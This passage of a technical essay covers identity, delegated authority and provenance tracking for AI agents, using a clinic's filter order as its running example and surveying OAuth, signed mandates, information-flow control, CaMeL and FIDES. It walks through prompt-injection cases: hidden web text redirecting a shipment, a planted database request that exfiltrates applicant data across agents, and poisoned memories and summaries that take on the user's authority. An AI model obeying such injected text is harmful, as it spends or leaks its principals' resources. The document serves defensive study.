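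Booth and colleagues asked the public whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, answered that the identity should persist and belong to an organisation, while permissions should be brief and specific to a task. This works well for billing, but judging reliability would also require a version record, such as hashes of the agent's model, instructions and list of tools. Supplier A could then keep the clinic's account open after Wednesday and still treat the agent's past performance with more caution. Memory is hard to include in this record because it may change on every run. Its hash would almost always be new, and supplier A could not tell from the hash whether the change was a harmless note about delivery times or a planted falsehood about supplier B.

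### Where the standards stand

NIST opened its project on agent identity in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, who asked basic questions such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In reply to a separate NIST request for information on securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry standards body, warned that people and agents expect detailed results from an identity infrastructure that "is still maturing in its use and deployment".

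In its August post, NIST is fairly optimistic about companies' own agents, for which it considers SPIFFE and OAuth a sound starting point. It is less optimistic about agents that consumers send to a shop, because the shop has little or no control over how those agents identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking for ways to issue agents with authenticators bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. It published a second post, on design tenets for agent identity systems, in October.

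Evidence of adoption is incomplete. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says that more than 150 organisations support it, but that figure does not show how many sign their cards or verify anyone else's. Otsuka and colleagues found commercial products that issue or check agent identities, including HashiCorp's Vault, which supports SPIFFE. The products they surveyed use incompatible formats and trust different issuers, so a supplier that wanted to accept agents from many companies might have to support several systems. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that US agencies do not yet have a unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

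For now, supplier A will receive many orders with no agent credential. Meunier and Major caution against drawing conclusions from a missing credential. Most web requests are unsigned, and a missing signature does not show that the sender is a person, is a program or is hiding something.

### The privacy objection

If every agent carried a permanent ID, the websites it visited could combine their records. Two suppliers could learn that the same clinic had looked at filters from both, how often it returned and perhaps how urgently it needed them. Chan and colleagues list more serious dangers. Less anonymity could expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers. Attackers could use leaked logs to find agents that handle valuable business, then plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents often use. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding agents to legal identities may not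 be appropriate for every use.

Meunier and Major advise signing with a key that represents a company or a role rather than a person. This protects the clinic manager but not the clinic. They also say that anyone who does not want their agent to identify itself should not use their protocol.

Selective disclosure lets an agent reveal some claims in a credential and hide the rest. An issuer normally signs a credential as a whole, so hiding one line would break the signature. In a selectively disclosable credential, the issuer replaces each claim with a hash of the claim combined with a random number, and signs the list of hashes. To show that it represents a licensed clinic, the agent sends that claim and its random number. Supplier A recomputes the hash and finds it on the signed list. Other claims, such as the clinic's address or budget, stay hidden, and the random numbers stop A from guessing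 the budget by hashing every plausible amount. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (February 2026) applies the technique to A2A Agent Cards.

Two suppliers that received the same signed list could still use it to match their records, even if each had seen different claims. To prevent this, the issuer can give the agent a separate credential and key for each supplier. Each key acts as a pseudonym, so a supplier can recognise a returning customer but can no longer match its records with the other supplier's.

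An operator with an unlimited supply of pseudonyms can mount a Sybil attack, posing as many independent customers. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. An issuer could limit each company to one pseudonym per supplier, and an intermediary could hold the legal identity behind each one. Both measures concentrate sensitive information in an organisation that may be hacked or give in to pressure.

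The objection is strongest against a single ID required everywhere, because relying parties need very different amounts of information. A website that lets an agent look at a product page may only need to limit how many pages the agent requests, and a pseudonym is enough for that. If Supplier A ships $1,920 of filters before being paid, it has good reason to ask which company will pay.

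## Passing authority from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

Even after supplier A knows which agent is ordering, it needs evidence that the clinic has allowed this agent to spend $1,920. The clinic has to grant that authority in a form that A can check. This becomes harder when the agent passes part of its authority to another agent.

### Impersonation and delegation

If the manager gives the purchasing agent her password, the agent impersonates her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation as any arrangement in which one party has another's rights and is indistinguishable from it. Even a token that expires after an hour allows impersonation if it names only the manager. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and everyone understands that it is acting for her.

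*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) argues that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action it is taking. In one example, a physician's text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with the physician's credentials. The agent can't process a specialist's video assessment, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it has not used all the information. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

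South and colleagues recommend that the service store the payment card and enforce the spending limit. If the manager instead pasted the card number into the agent's context and asked it to stay under $2,000, the limit would depend on the model following her instruction.

Some agents cannot easily avoid impersonating their users. When an agent clicks through a website in a browser, the site can hardly distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation.

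### A token for one order

An on-behalf-of flow replaces the shared password with a token that names both the manager and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) describes such a flow for AI agents, in which an authorisation server issues the tokens. Suppose supplier A runs such a server for customers with an account.

1. The purchasing agent gives its identifier to the app in which the manager works. The app tries to place the order, and A's ordering service refuses because the app has no valid token.
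2. The app sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server. She logs in there, so the agent never sees her password. The server shows her the app, the agent and the permissions they want.
3. She consents, and the server gives the app a short-lived, single-use code for this combination of manager, app and agent.
4. The app returns the code together with a token that proves the agent's own identity. The server checks that this is the agent the manager approved.
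5. The server issues a signed access token, which the app sends with the order.

The contents of that token might look like this, with the time written out for readability:

```
{
  "iss": "supplier-a-login",
  "aud": "supplier-a-orders",
  "sub": "manager@clinic.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-17" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "filter_purchase",
    "actions": ["view_prices", "reserve", "buy"],
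    "max_quantity": 40,
    "max_total_usd": 2000
  }],
  "exp": "today, 3:00 pm"
}
```

The first two fields give the token's issuer and intended service. "Sub" is the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" is the actor. Supplier A's ordering service verifies the signature, the intended service and the expiry time, then compares the order with the limits. An order for 40 filters costing $1,920 passes. An order for 41 would cost $1,968, within the $2,000 limit, but would fail because it exceeds the quantity limit.

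A's service also has to track spending under the token. The token does not change with use, so a second order for $1,920 would also pass unless the service had subtracted the first from the $2,000 limit. The token does not limit spending elsewhere, so with a similar token from supplier B, the agent could spend $2,000 at each supplier.

Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026 without a newer version. The "act" field comes from the token exchange standard, so developers can use it without the draft.

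### Permissions that are too broad, stolen or altered

Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels such as "orders", which might let the agent place an order of any size. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a structured field, "authorization_details", which can express a permission such as transferring 45 euros to one named merchant. The server uses these details when it asks for consent. It must reject any field it does not recognise, which prevents it from approving a condition it does not understand.

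Every service an agent visits receives a copy of the token the agent presents, so a dishonest supplier could also try that copy elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes an extension that prevents this by tying the token to a key. The sender must sign a new proof with that key for each request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. It does not cover the body of the request, so the encrypted connection has to protect the order itself.

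Fett and colleagues exclude attacks by malicious code inside the client, since such code can use the key itself. An agent that obeys an injected instruction presents much the same problem, because its own software will sign a valid proof for the harmful order.

Token exchange is for services that call other services. Suppose A's ordering service needs a separate warehouse service to set the filters aside. If it forwarded the agent's token, the warehouse could spend the clinic's money. If it used only its own login, the request would not show which customer it was for. Instead, it trades the agent's token at the authorisation server for a new one that works only at the warehouse and only for reserving 40 filters. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute. The ordering service should also send proof of its own identity. In another of their examples, a service that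 sends only the customer's token gets back one that lets it impersonate the customer.

Inside A's network, the order may pass through programs for stock, billing and shipping. An attacker who controlled one of them could invent an order or change 40 filters to 400. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that carries the customer's identity and the original order details through all these programs, so that each can detect a change. The token lasts minutes at most and works only among systems under common security rules. By August 2026, the IETF working group had reached consensus on the draft and planned to submit it for approval in December. Another draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds the "act" field so that the internal programs can also identify the agent that placed the order.

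### Each grant within the one before

The purchasing agent now wants the search agent to look up the clinic's prices at supplier A and, if stock is low, pay a small deposit to reserve some filters. It should not pass on the authority to buy. The general rule, called attenuation, is that each grant must be a subset of the one before. If P(G) is the set of actions that a grant G permits, then every further grant must satisfy

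P(Gₙ₊₁) ⊆ P(Gₙ)

| | Manager to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to search agent | Search agent to a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | View prices, reserve, buy | View prices, reserve | View prices, reserve |
| Spending limit | $2,000 | $60 | $100 |
| Expires | 3:00 pm | 2:30 pm | 2:15 pm |
| Within the previous grant? | First grant | Yes | No, because $100 is more than $60 |

The rule applies to every limit separately. A grant to the helper for $50 until 2:45 pm would also break the rule, because it would outlast the search agent's authority.

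Attenuation alone does not keep total spending within a budget. Suppose the purchasing agent splits the order among three sub-agents and allows each to spend $1,500. Each grant is within the original $2,000, but together they permit $4,500. Either the purchasing agent has to divide the $2,000 among them, or A's service has to count all their orders against a single $2,000 limit.

Checking that one grant is within another can also be difficult. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare any two sets of authorisation details, because their meaning depends on the service. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. If the manager's $2,000 limit excludes tax and a sub-agent's $1,950 limit includes it, a general-purpose server has no rule for comparing them.

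Most people give an agent a goal without stating the limits on what it may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "summarize and send the report", which doesn't specify permitted recipients, files or a deadline. The model has to infer these, and a sub-agent asked only to summarise may inherit permission to send. The survey uses the term "authority drift" for cases where the permission at the end of a chain of delegation is broader, lasts longer or is harder to attribute than the one the person gave.

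### Verifying and cancelling a chain

If the search agent obtains its token through token exchange, the token can list the manager as "sub" and the search agent as "act", with the purchasing agent nested inside as an earlier actor. Supplier A can see the whole history, but Jones and colleagues require it to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". A must also rely on the authorisation server's record of those earlier steps, because the purchasing agent has signed nothing in the token.

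*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which each agent signs the grant it makes. A verifier starts with the last grant and works back to the first. At each step it checks that the signature is valid, that the grant is within the scope of the previous one, and that nobody has revoked it. It then checks the original token against the issuing system's key. One invalid link invalidates the whole chain. The verifier may not reuse earlier results. Separate rules determine which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a chain can be.

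Signatures do not show whether the agents passed the task on intact. Surapani and colleagues point out that each agent may give the next only a partial description of the task, so the last agent can be properly authenticated and still do something the person never wanted.

Chains that cross organisations are harder still. South considers existing OAuth methods sound for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation, but finds significant gaps beyond that. If the search firm's server issued the search agent's token, supplier A would have to trust that server and work out what the token's permissions mean in A's system. Surapani and colleagues add that the organisations must agree how much of the chain to reveal to each service. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards also lack a consistent way to represent an acting agent across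 the main types of token.

Sharing an agent can cause trouble even within a single organisation. Suppose two managers, with spending limits of $2,000 and $500, discuss an order with the same agent in a chat channel. It is unclear whose limit applies, and South found no popular protocol for such cases.

Suppose the manager cancels the whole order at 2:10 pm. Supplier A's server can stop accepting the purchasing agent's token, but the search agent holds a separate token that expires at 2:30. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that does not closely link the old token to the new one, so revoking the first leaves the second valid unless the developers have arranged otherwise. A Transaction Token may expire later than the token it came from, if the issuer's policy allows it.

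South describes timely revocation as largely unsolved. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets organisations notify each other of security events in near real time, but every service has to listen for the notices and act on them. An issuer can limit the damage in advance by allowing a token only a fixed number of uses. A search agent with permission for one deposit of at most $60 can't cost the clinic more than that, even if the revocation notice arrives late.

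### Narrowing a token without its issuer

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server for every new grant. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens avoid this by letting the holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting the server.

A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a code that protects the list. The code comes from HMAC, a type of hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. If K is a key known only to supplier A, the codes for the filter order are:

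s₀ = HMAC(K, "clinic account")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "spend at most $2,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "reserve only, spend at most $60")

The purchasing agent holds the first two texts and s₁. It adds the third text, computes s₂ without needing K, and gives the three texts and s₂ to the search agent. The search agent cannot remove the $60 caveat, because it would need s₁ and has no practical way to compute it from s₂. It can add "spend at most $100", but A enforces every caveat, so the limit remains $60, which is lower than both $100 and the original $2,000. A checks the token by recomputing the codes from K and comparing the last one with the code it received.

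Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a Biscuit as a sequence of signed blocks that can contain facts, rules and checks in a small logic language, and that a service can evaluate offline.

| | Central token server | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | The server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Who can check it | Services that trust the server | Whoever has the secret key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
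| How to stop it early | The server refuses new tokens and can notify services | Every service needs a list or an online check | Every service needs a list or an online check |

In South's comparison, offline tokens are faster and don't depend on a central server, but a central server simplifies policy and revocation. The central server seems the better choice for the filter order, since a language model may take several seconds over each step and another request would hardly be noticeable. Offline tokens make more sense for an agent that starts hundreds of short-lived sub-agents, particularly if each does something minor and reversible.

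### Signed purchase mandates

If the clinic later denies having wanted the filters, supplier A needs evidence of what the manager asked for. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, provides this evidence as signed mandates. South explains how it works. The manager first signs an Intent Mandate, for example to buy 40 air filters of a certain size for at most $2,000. Once the agent finds an offer, a Cart Mandate records the purchase of 40 filters from A at $48 each. The manager normally signs this too. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate for her, but only if the cart precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate.

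These records would protect supplier A in a billing dispute, but the clinic would not get its $280 back, because the cart matched the intent. The manager could have asked for the cheapest suitable filter, but someone would still have had to decide whether a filter under a supposed recall was suitable.

The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It gives an agent a special payment token in place of the card number, so the network can recognise that agent's purchases. Visa announced Intelligent Commerce the same month and published the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Under this protocol, agents sign their requests to shops using the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. Also in October, South described AP2 as new and as one of several emerging standards. Another was KYAPay, which combines verified identity and payment details in one token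 so that an agent can buy from a shop where its user has no account.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that a company let its customers use. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file for its debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote it. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem.

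Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of it, in which an outsider uses text to exploit the user's authority. Suppose hidden text on a web page tells the purchasing agent to send the clinic's filters to a different address, and the agent orders 40 filters for $1,920. Its token is genuine, it signs with the right key and the order is within every limit, so supplier A ships the filters to a stranger. The mechanisms described so far establish that the agent may place such an order, but they don't check why it did.

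Tighter grants still help, since A would have refused the order if the token had included the clinic's address. Surapani and colleagues want a program outside the model to check every tool call this way and to treat the model's choice as a proposal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying each permission to a purpose that a person has declared. This approach blocks actions outside that purpose without having to detect the injected text, and the paper reports near-perfect resistance to injection on standard benchmarks.

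That result is plausible for purposes as definite as "deliver to this address". But a declared purpose of buying suitable filters would not have stopped supplier A's recall claim, because the claim did not lead the agent to do anything forbidden. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read the clinic's files and send email can leak the files, unless something restricts which information it may send.

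### Asking a person first

The clinic could require the manager to approve the order before the agent pays. Under Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, another standard that South recommends, the request goes to her phone with a short description of the action. The agent can continue with other work while it waits.

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions works less well as the requests multiply. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to review individually. People who receive too many requests may start approving them by reflex, which South and NIST call consent fatigue. NIST compares this to an attack in which a criminal sends login requests to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. It also warns that agents can use the same channel to ask people for their passwords.

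The comparison with login requests does not show how often people approve an agent's requests without thinking, but researchers have measured responses to older prompts. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, and only 3% of their survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. The following year Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people often heeded them. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of security certificate warnings, but Firefox users clicked through only about a third, and users of both browsers clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. The design of a warning and how often people see it probably explain part of the difference.

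This suggests requiring approval only for the few actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. The clinic could let the agent view prices and reserve stock freely, enforce the $2,000 limit in software, and require the manager's approval only before payment. The content of the request matters too. She would probably approve "Buy 40 filters from supplier A for $1,920?" because the total is under her limit. She would have a reason to call supplier B if the request also included B's price of $1,640 and explained that the agent ruled B out over a recall reported by supplier A. The purchasing agent could include the source of the recall report only if it still had a record of it.

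## Tracking where an agent's information came from

Surapani and colleagues describe two graphs, one for an agent's permissions and one for its sources, that meet at every tool call. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom and determines what the agent may do. The provenance graph records where each piece of content came from, which helps determine whether that content should be able to prompt an action. In the filter order, the delegation graph correctly leads from the purchasing agent back to the clinic manager, but the provenance graph leads back to supplier A, which stood to gain from the sale.

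### The order as a graph

In 2013 the W3C published PROV, a general standard for describing how data came about. It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a prompt or an order. An activity is something that happens over time, such as fetching the page. An agent, in PROV's sense, is anyone or anything responsible for an activity or an entity. This includes people, organisations and ordinary programs, so the clinic manager is an agent too. The main relations point from a result back to what led to it.

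| PROV relation | Example from the filter order |
|---|---|
| used (activity to entity) | The search agent's model call used a prompt |
| wasGeneratedBy (entity to activity) | The report came out of that model call |
| wasDerivedFrom (entity to entity) | The report draws on supplier A's page |
| wasInformedBy (activity to activity) | The purchase followed from a model call |
| wasAssociatedWith (activity to agent) | The purchasing agent carried out the purchase |
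| wasAttributedTo (entity to agent) | Supplier A is responsible for its page |

PROV has no specific categories for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, each tool execution and model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. It also stores the model's name, provider and settings, and links a tool execution to the model calls that informed it. To use the open-source software, a programmer adds one line above a tool's code and routes model calls through a wrapper, and the software then records this information.

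They tried it on a workflow modelled on one for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model chooses the control settings for each layer, and each choice feeds into the next, so one invented reading of the data could spoil everything printed after it. An engineer can trace a faulty decision back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and forward to the layers it affected.

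The same backward trace works for the filter order:

1. A purchase call generated the order for 40 filters from supplier A. The purchasing agent's last model call informed it.
2. That model call used a prompt containing the manager's request and the search agent's report.
3. The search agent's model call generated the report.
4. That model call used a prompt containing the text of A's page and B's page.
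5. A's page, with its sentence about a recall, is attributed to supplier A.

In practice the trace might stop at the second step, because the search firm holds the records for the remaining steps. The purchasing agent's operator can continue only if the firm shares them. The graph also links whole pages to whole reports, so unless the search agent recorded a source for each claim, someone has to search the stored copy of A's page to find the sentence about the recall.

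### What influenced the result and what supports it

This path shows that A's page could have affected the order, but not that it changed the outcome or was good evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates these questions. It defines execution provenance as the full graph of one agent run, with a type for every relation. Evidence tracing is a narrower view of the same run that leaves out causes and procedures and keeps the relations that bear on whether the content supports a claim. The survey defines nine relations.

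| Question | Relations | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did a step read or write? | Use, generate, update | The harness can usually log it |
| What changed the outcome? | Trigger, depend on | Usually by rerunning the task without the item |
| Which text did this text come from? | Derive | By checking whether one is a transformation of the other |
| Does the content back the claim? | Support, contradict, invalidate | A person or a model has to judge |

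The information that influenced an agent's decision can differ from the information that counts for or against it. Suppose the purchasing agent's memory held an outdated note that the clinic had a contract with supplier A, and this note decided the choice. The note influenced the order but gave no valid reason for it. Suppose also that the search agent retrieved a notice from B, dated the same day, stating that none of its filters was under recall, and ignored it. The notice contradicted the search agent's report but had no influence on it. An investigator would miss the notice by looking only at causes, and might miss the note by looking only at evidence.

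Supplier A's sentence is harder to classify. It influenced the order and its wording matches the claim in the report, so a judge who only compared the two texts would probably record it as support. A stricter judge would also ask whether A is a suitable source for claims about B's products.

More detailed logging does not answer either question. An operator can see from a log that the recall sentence was in the prompt, but to find out whether it mattered, they have to run the agent again without it, probably several times because the model may choose differently on the same input. If the search agent cites A's page, the citation is only the agent's own report of what it relied on. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders of auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on a way to replay runs and a consistent procedure for judging support, rather than on word-by-word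 logs.

The survey covers 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards. Its authors started with 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria. They found three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as verifying claims, blocking unsafe actions and recovering from errors. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to result. Few works report traces protected against later alteration. Such protection matters when the auditor and the keeper of the record are different parties. The authors classified the works without an independent second coder, and a system outside their citation network could already have closed one of these gaps.

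### Labels that follow the data

An operator can also use provenance while the agent is running, to stop an action before it happens. The usual method is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Every piece of data has a label that states how far to trust it and who may read it. Whatever a program computes from several inputs takes the most restrictive value found among them:

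label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, works on each part of the label separately. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. For confidentiality, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the set of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the readers that both sets have in common. The output's label can therefore be more restrictive than that of any single input. In the filter order, assuming the search request contained nothing confidential, the labels would be:

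| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request, including the $2,000 limit | Trusted | The clinic |
| Supplier A's page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Search agent's report | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Purchasing agent's context (request and report) | Untrusted | The clinic |
| Order that the model writes from this context | Untrusted | The clinic |

The report may not have affected the order the model wrote, but nobody can reliably tell from outside the model, so the cautious rule is to assume that every input affected every output.

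Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for tool calls. An agent may take a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, and it may send data only to permitted readers. The order fails both policies because it is untrusted and supplier A is not among its permitted readers. These policies would have prevented the overpayment, but they would also have blocked an honest purchase from B.

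The clinic can't buy anything without controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases specified confidential information, from endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. The clinic could declassify the quantity and delivery address for whichever supplier the agent chooses, while keeping its budget private. It could also endorse web prices for comparing offers. Each exception may let an attacker through, so a good design needs few.

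### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al., Microsoft) reduce the need for exceptions by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program before anyone has fetched any outside data. A quarantined model processes the outside data but has no tools. For the filter order, the program might be:

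```
report = search_agent("Find suitable filters, prices and recalls")
choice = quarantined_model("Pick the cheapest not under recall", report)
buy(item=choice, quantity=40, max_total=2000, deliver_to=clinic_address)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values depend on which sources. Before each tool call, it checks the labels of the arguments against a policy. The clinic could require that the delivery address come from its own records. If a web page contains hidden instructions to ship the filters elsewhere, they end up inside "report", where they cannot add a line to the program or change the address. Outside data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs.

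FIDES lets its planning model work step by step instead of writing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's context less trusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass this name to another tool, or ask a quarantined model about the contents and store the answer in a second variable. If the planner has to see an answer to choose its next step, it can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted source, since one bit has little room for an injected command.

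One bit is enough for supplier A to get B ruled out, though. If the planner queries the quarantined model about whether B's filter is under recall, the model returns "yes" and the planner rules out B.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without the restricted answers, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks planted in the data. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The percentages below show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column counts the attacks that succeeded in separate runs, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

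| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES blocked every attack because of its policy checks. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked, which raised the completion rate by about 8 percentage points on average. With o1, a stronger model at the time, the advantage over the basic agent grew to 16 points. But FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks. Many of these require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

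According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL also "eliminates nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo", with comparable task performance. More recent tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) were less favourable on task performance. They used five models in systems where one agent delegates to several others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

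On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The measured benefit for a strong model is therefore small on these attacks, although the measured drawbacks are not small. The case for CaMeL depends on attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that determined human and automated attackers who adapt to their target have successfully attacked every leading model that researchers have tested at scale.

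### When labels spread to everything

The cautious label rule only ever makes labels more restrictive, a problem researchers call label creep. In a long task, one untrusted page can leave every later step labeled untrusted, and one confidential file can make every later message undeliverable.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far labels spread when several agents share a task. Most of their experiments used tasks with 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. Routing all messages through a central coordinator spread labels further than having agents send results directly to whoever needed them. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the coordinator raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points. Adding agents reduced the spread, as did limiting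 the sensitive tools to a few of them. But connecting more agents directly creates many more channels to monitor, and labels still spread in the best arrangement. The simulation contained no language model, so it measured how many steps would carry a restrictive label, not how many tasks would fail.

Another approach is to pass on a label only when the data influenced the output. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that one such method agrees with the strict rule in at least 85% of cases and marks considerably less data. However, the guarantee no longer holds, because a wrong estimate of influence lets untrusted data pass as trusted.

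### How an origin gets lost

A system can also lose labels that it should keep. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted a request in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. All three agents in the system ran CaMeL. The coordinator and the agent that queried the database both treated the database's contents as data. But the coordinator placed the summary inside its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and sent the email.

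Their remedy splits each message between agents into two parts. One part contains instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output. Everything else is sent as labelled data that the receiving planner cannot read directly. This stopped every attack in their tests and lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. They studied agents within one system. If a clinic's agent exchanged messages with an outside search firm, the clinic would also have to trust the labels the firm attached.

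Summaries and memory create the same difficulty over time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes provenance loss, in which a stored item no longer has a record of its source, from laundering, in which the item then appears to have more authority than its source deserved. Suppose the purchasing agent finishes the order and saves the note "Supplier B's filter is under recall". When it places next year's order, it will still have the claim but no record that the claim came from supplier A. If the note instead reads "The clinic avoids supplier B", supplier A's claim now looks like the clinic's own preference.

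Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often this leads to harm. They had small open models write memories from material that included hostile web pages, and later gave an agent a task in which it could act on those memories. In one example, a page suggests resuming a workflow in future, and the model stores this as the user's own workflow. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the agent carried out the unauthorised action in 93.3% of the synthetic cases. A filter that looked for injected prompts made no difference, because the rewriting had removed the suspicious wording. The prompt for writing memories did not ask the models to keep track of sources. A more careful prompt might do better, but the researchers do not rely on one.

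They propose a rule that a claim in memory may have no more authority than the least trusted source behind it:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority(source₁), …, authority(sourceₙ))

The platform, rather than the model, records the source of each memory. Before a purchase, a program looks up the memories that support it and requires at least one that the user has confirmed. In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action passed this check, and confirmed purchases still went through. The result depends on correct records, since a page wrongly stored as a user's message would pass the check.

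Several other systems label data with its origin when it is written, for the same reason. In *Kairos* (2026), any location an agent writes to inherits the combined labels of everything the agent has read before. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to the output of a quarantined model, so an attacker cannot remove a text's labels by having the model rephrase it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adds a machine-checked proof that paraphrasing or repeating a memory does not change its authority.

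### Summaries that replace the user's words

When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, 2026). The harness inserted every summary as a message from the user, so text that a model had condensed from web pages and files took on the user's role.

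This defeats a type of defence that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. In one test, the user had stated the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data. A leading model then wrote a summary, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent. A second model derived the permissions from the summary. These permissions allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one second model and in 59% with another. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

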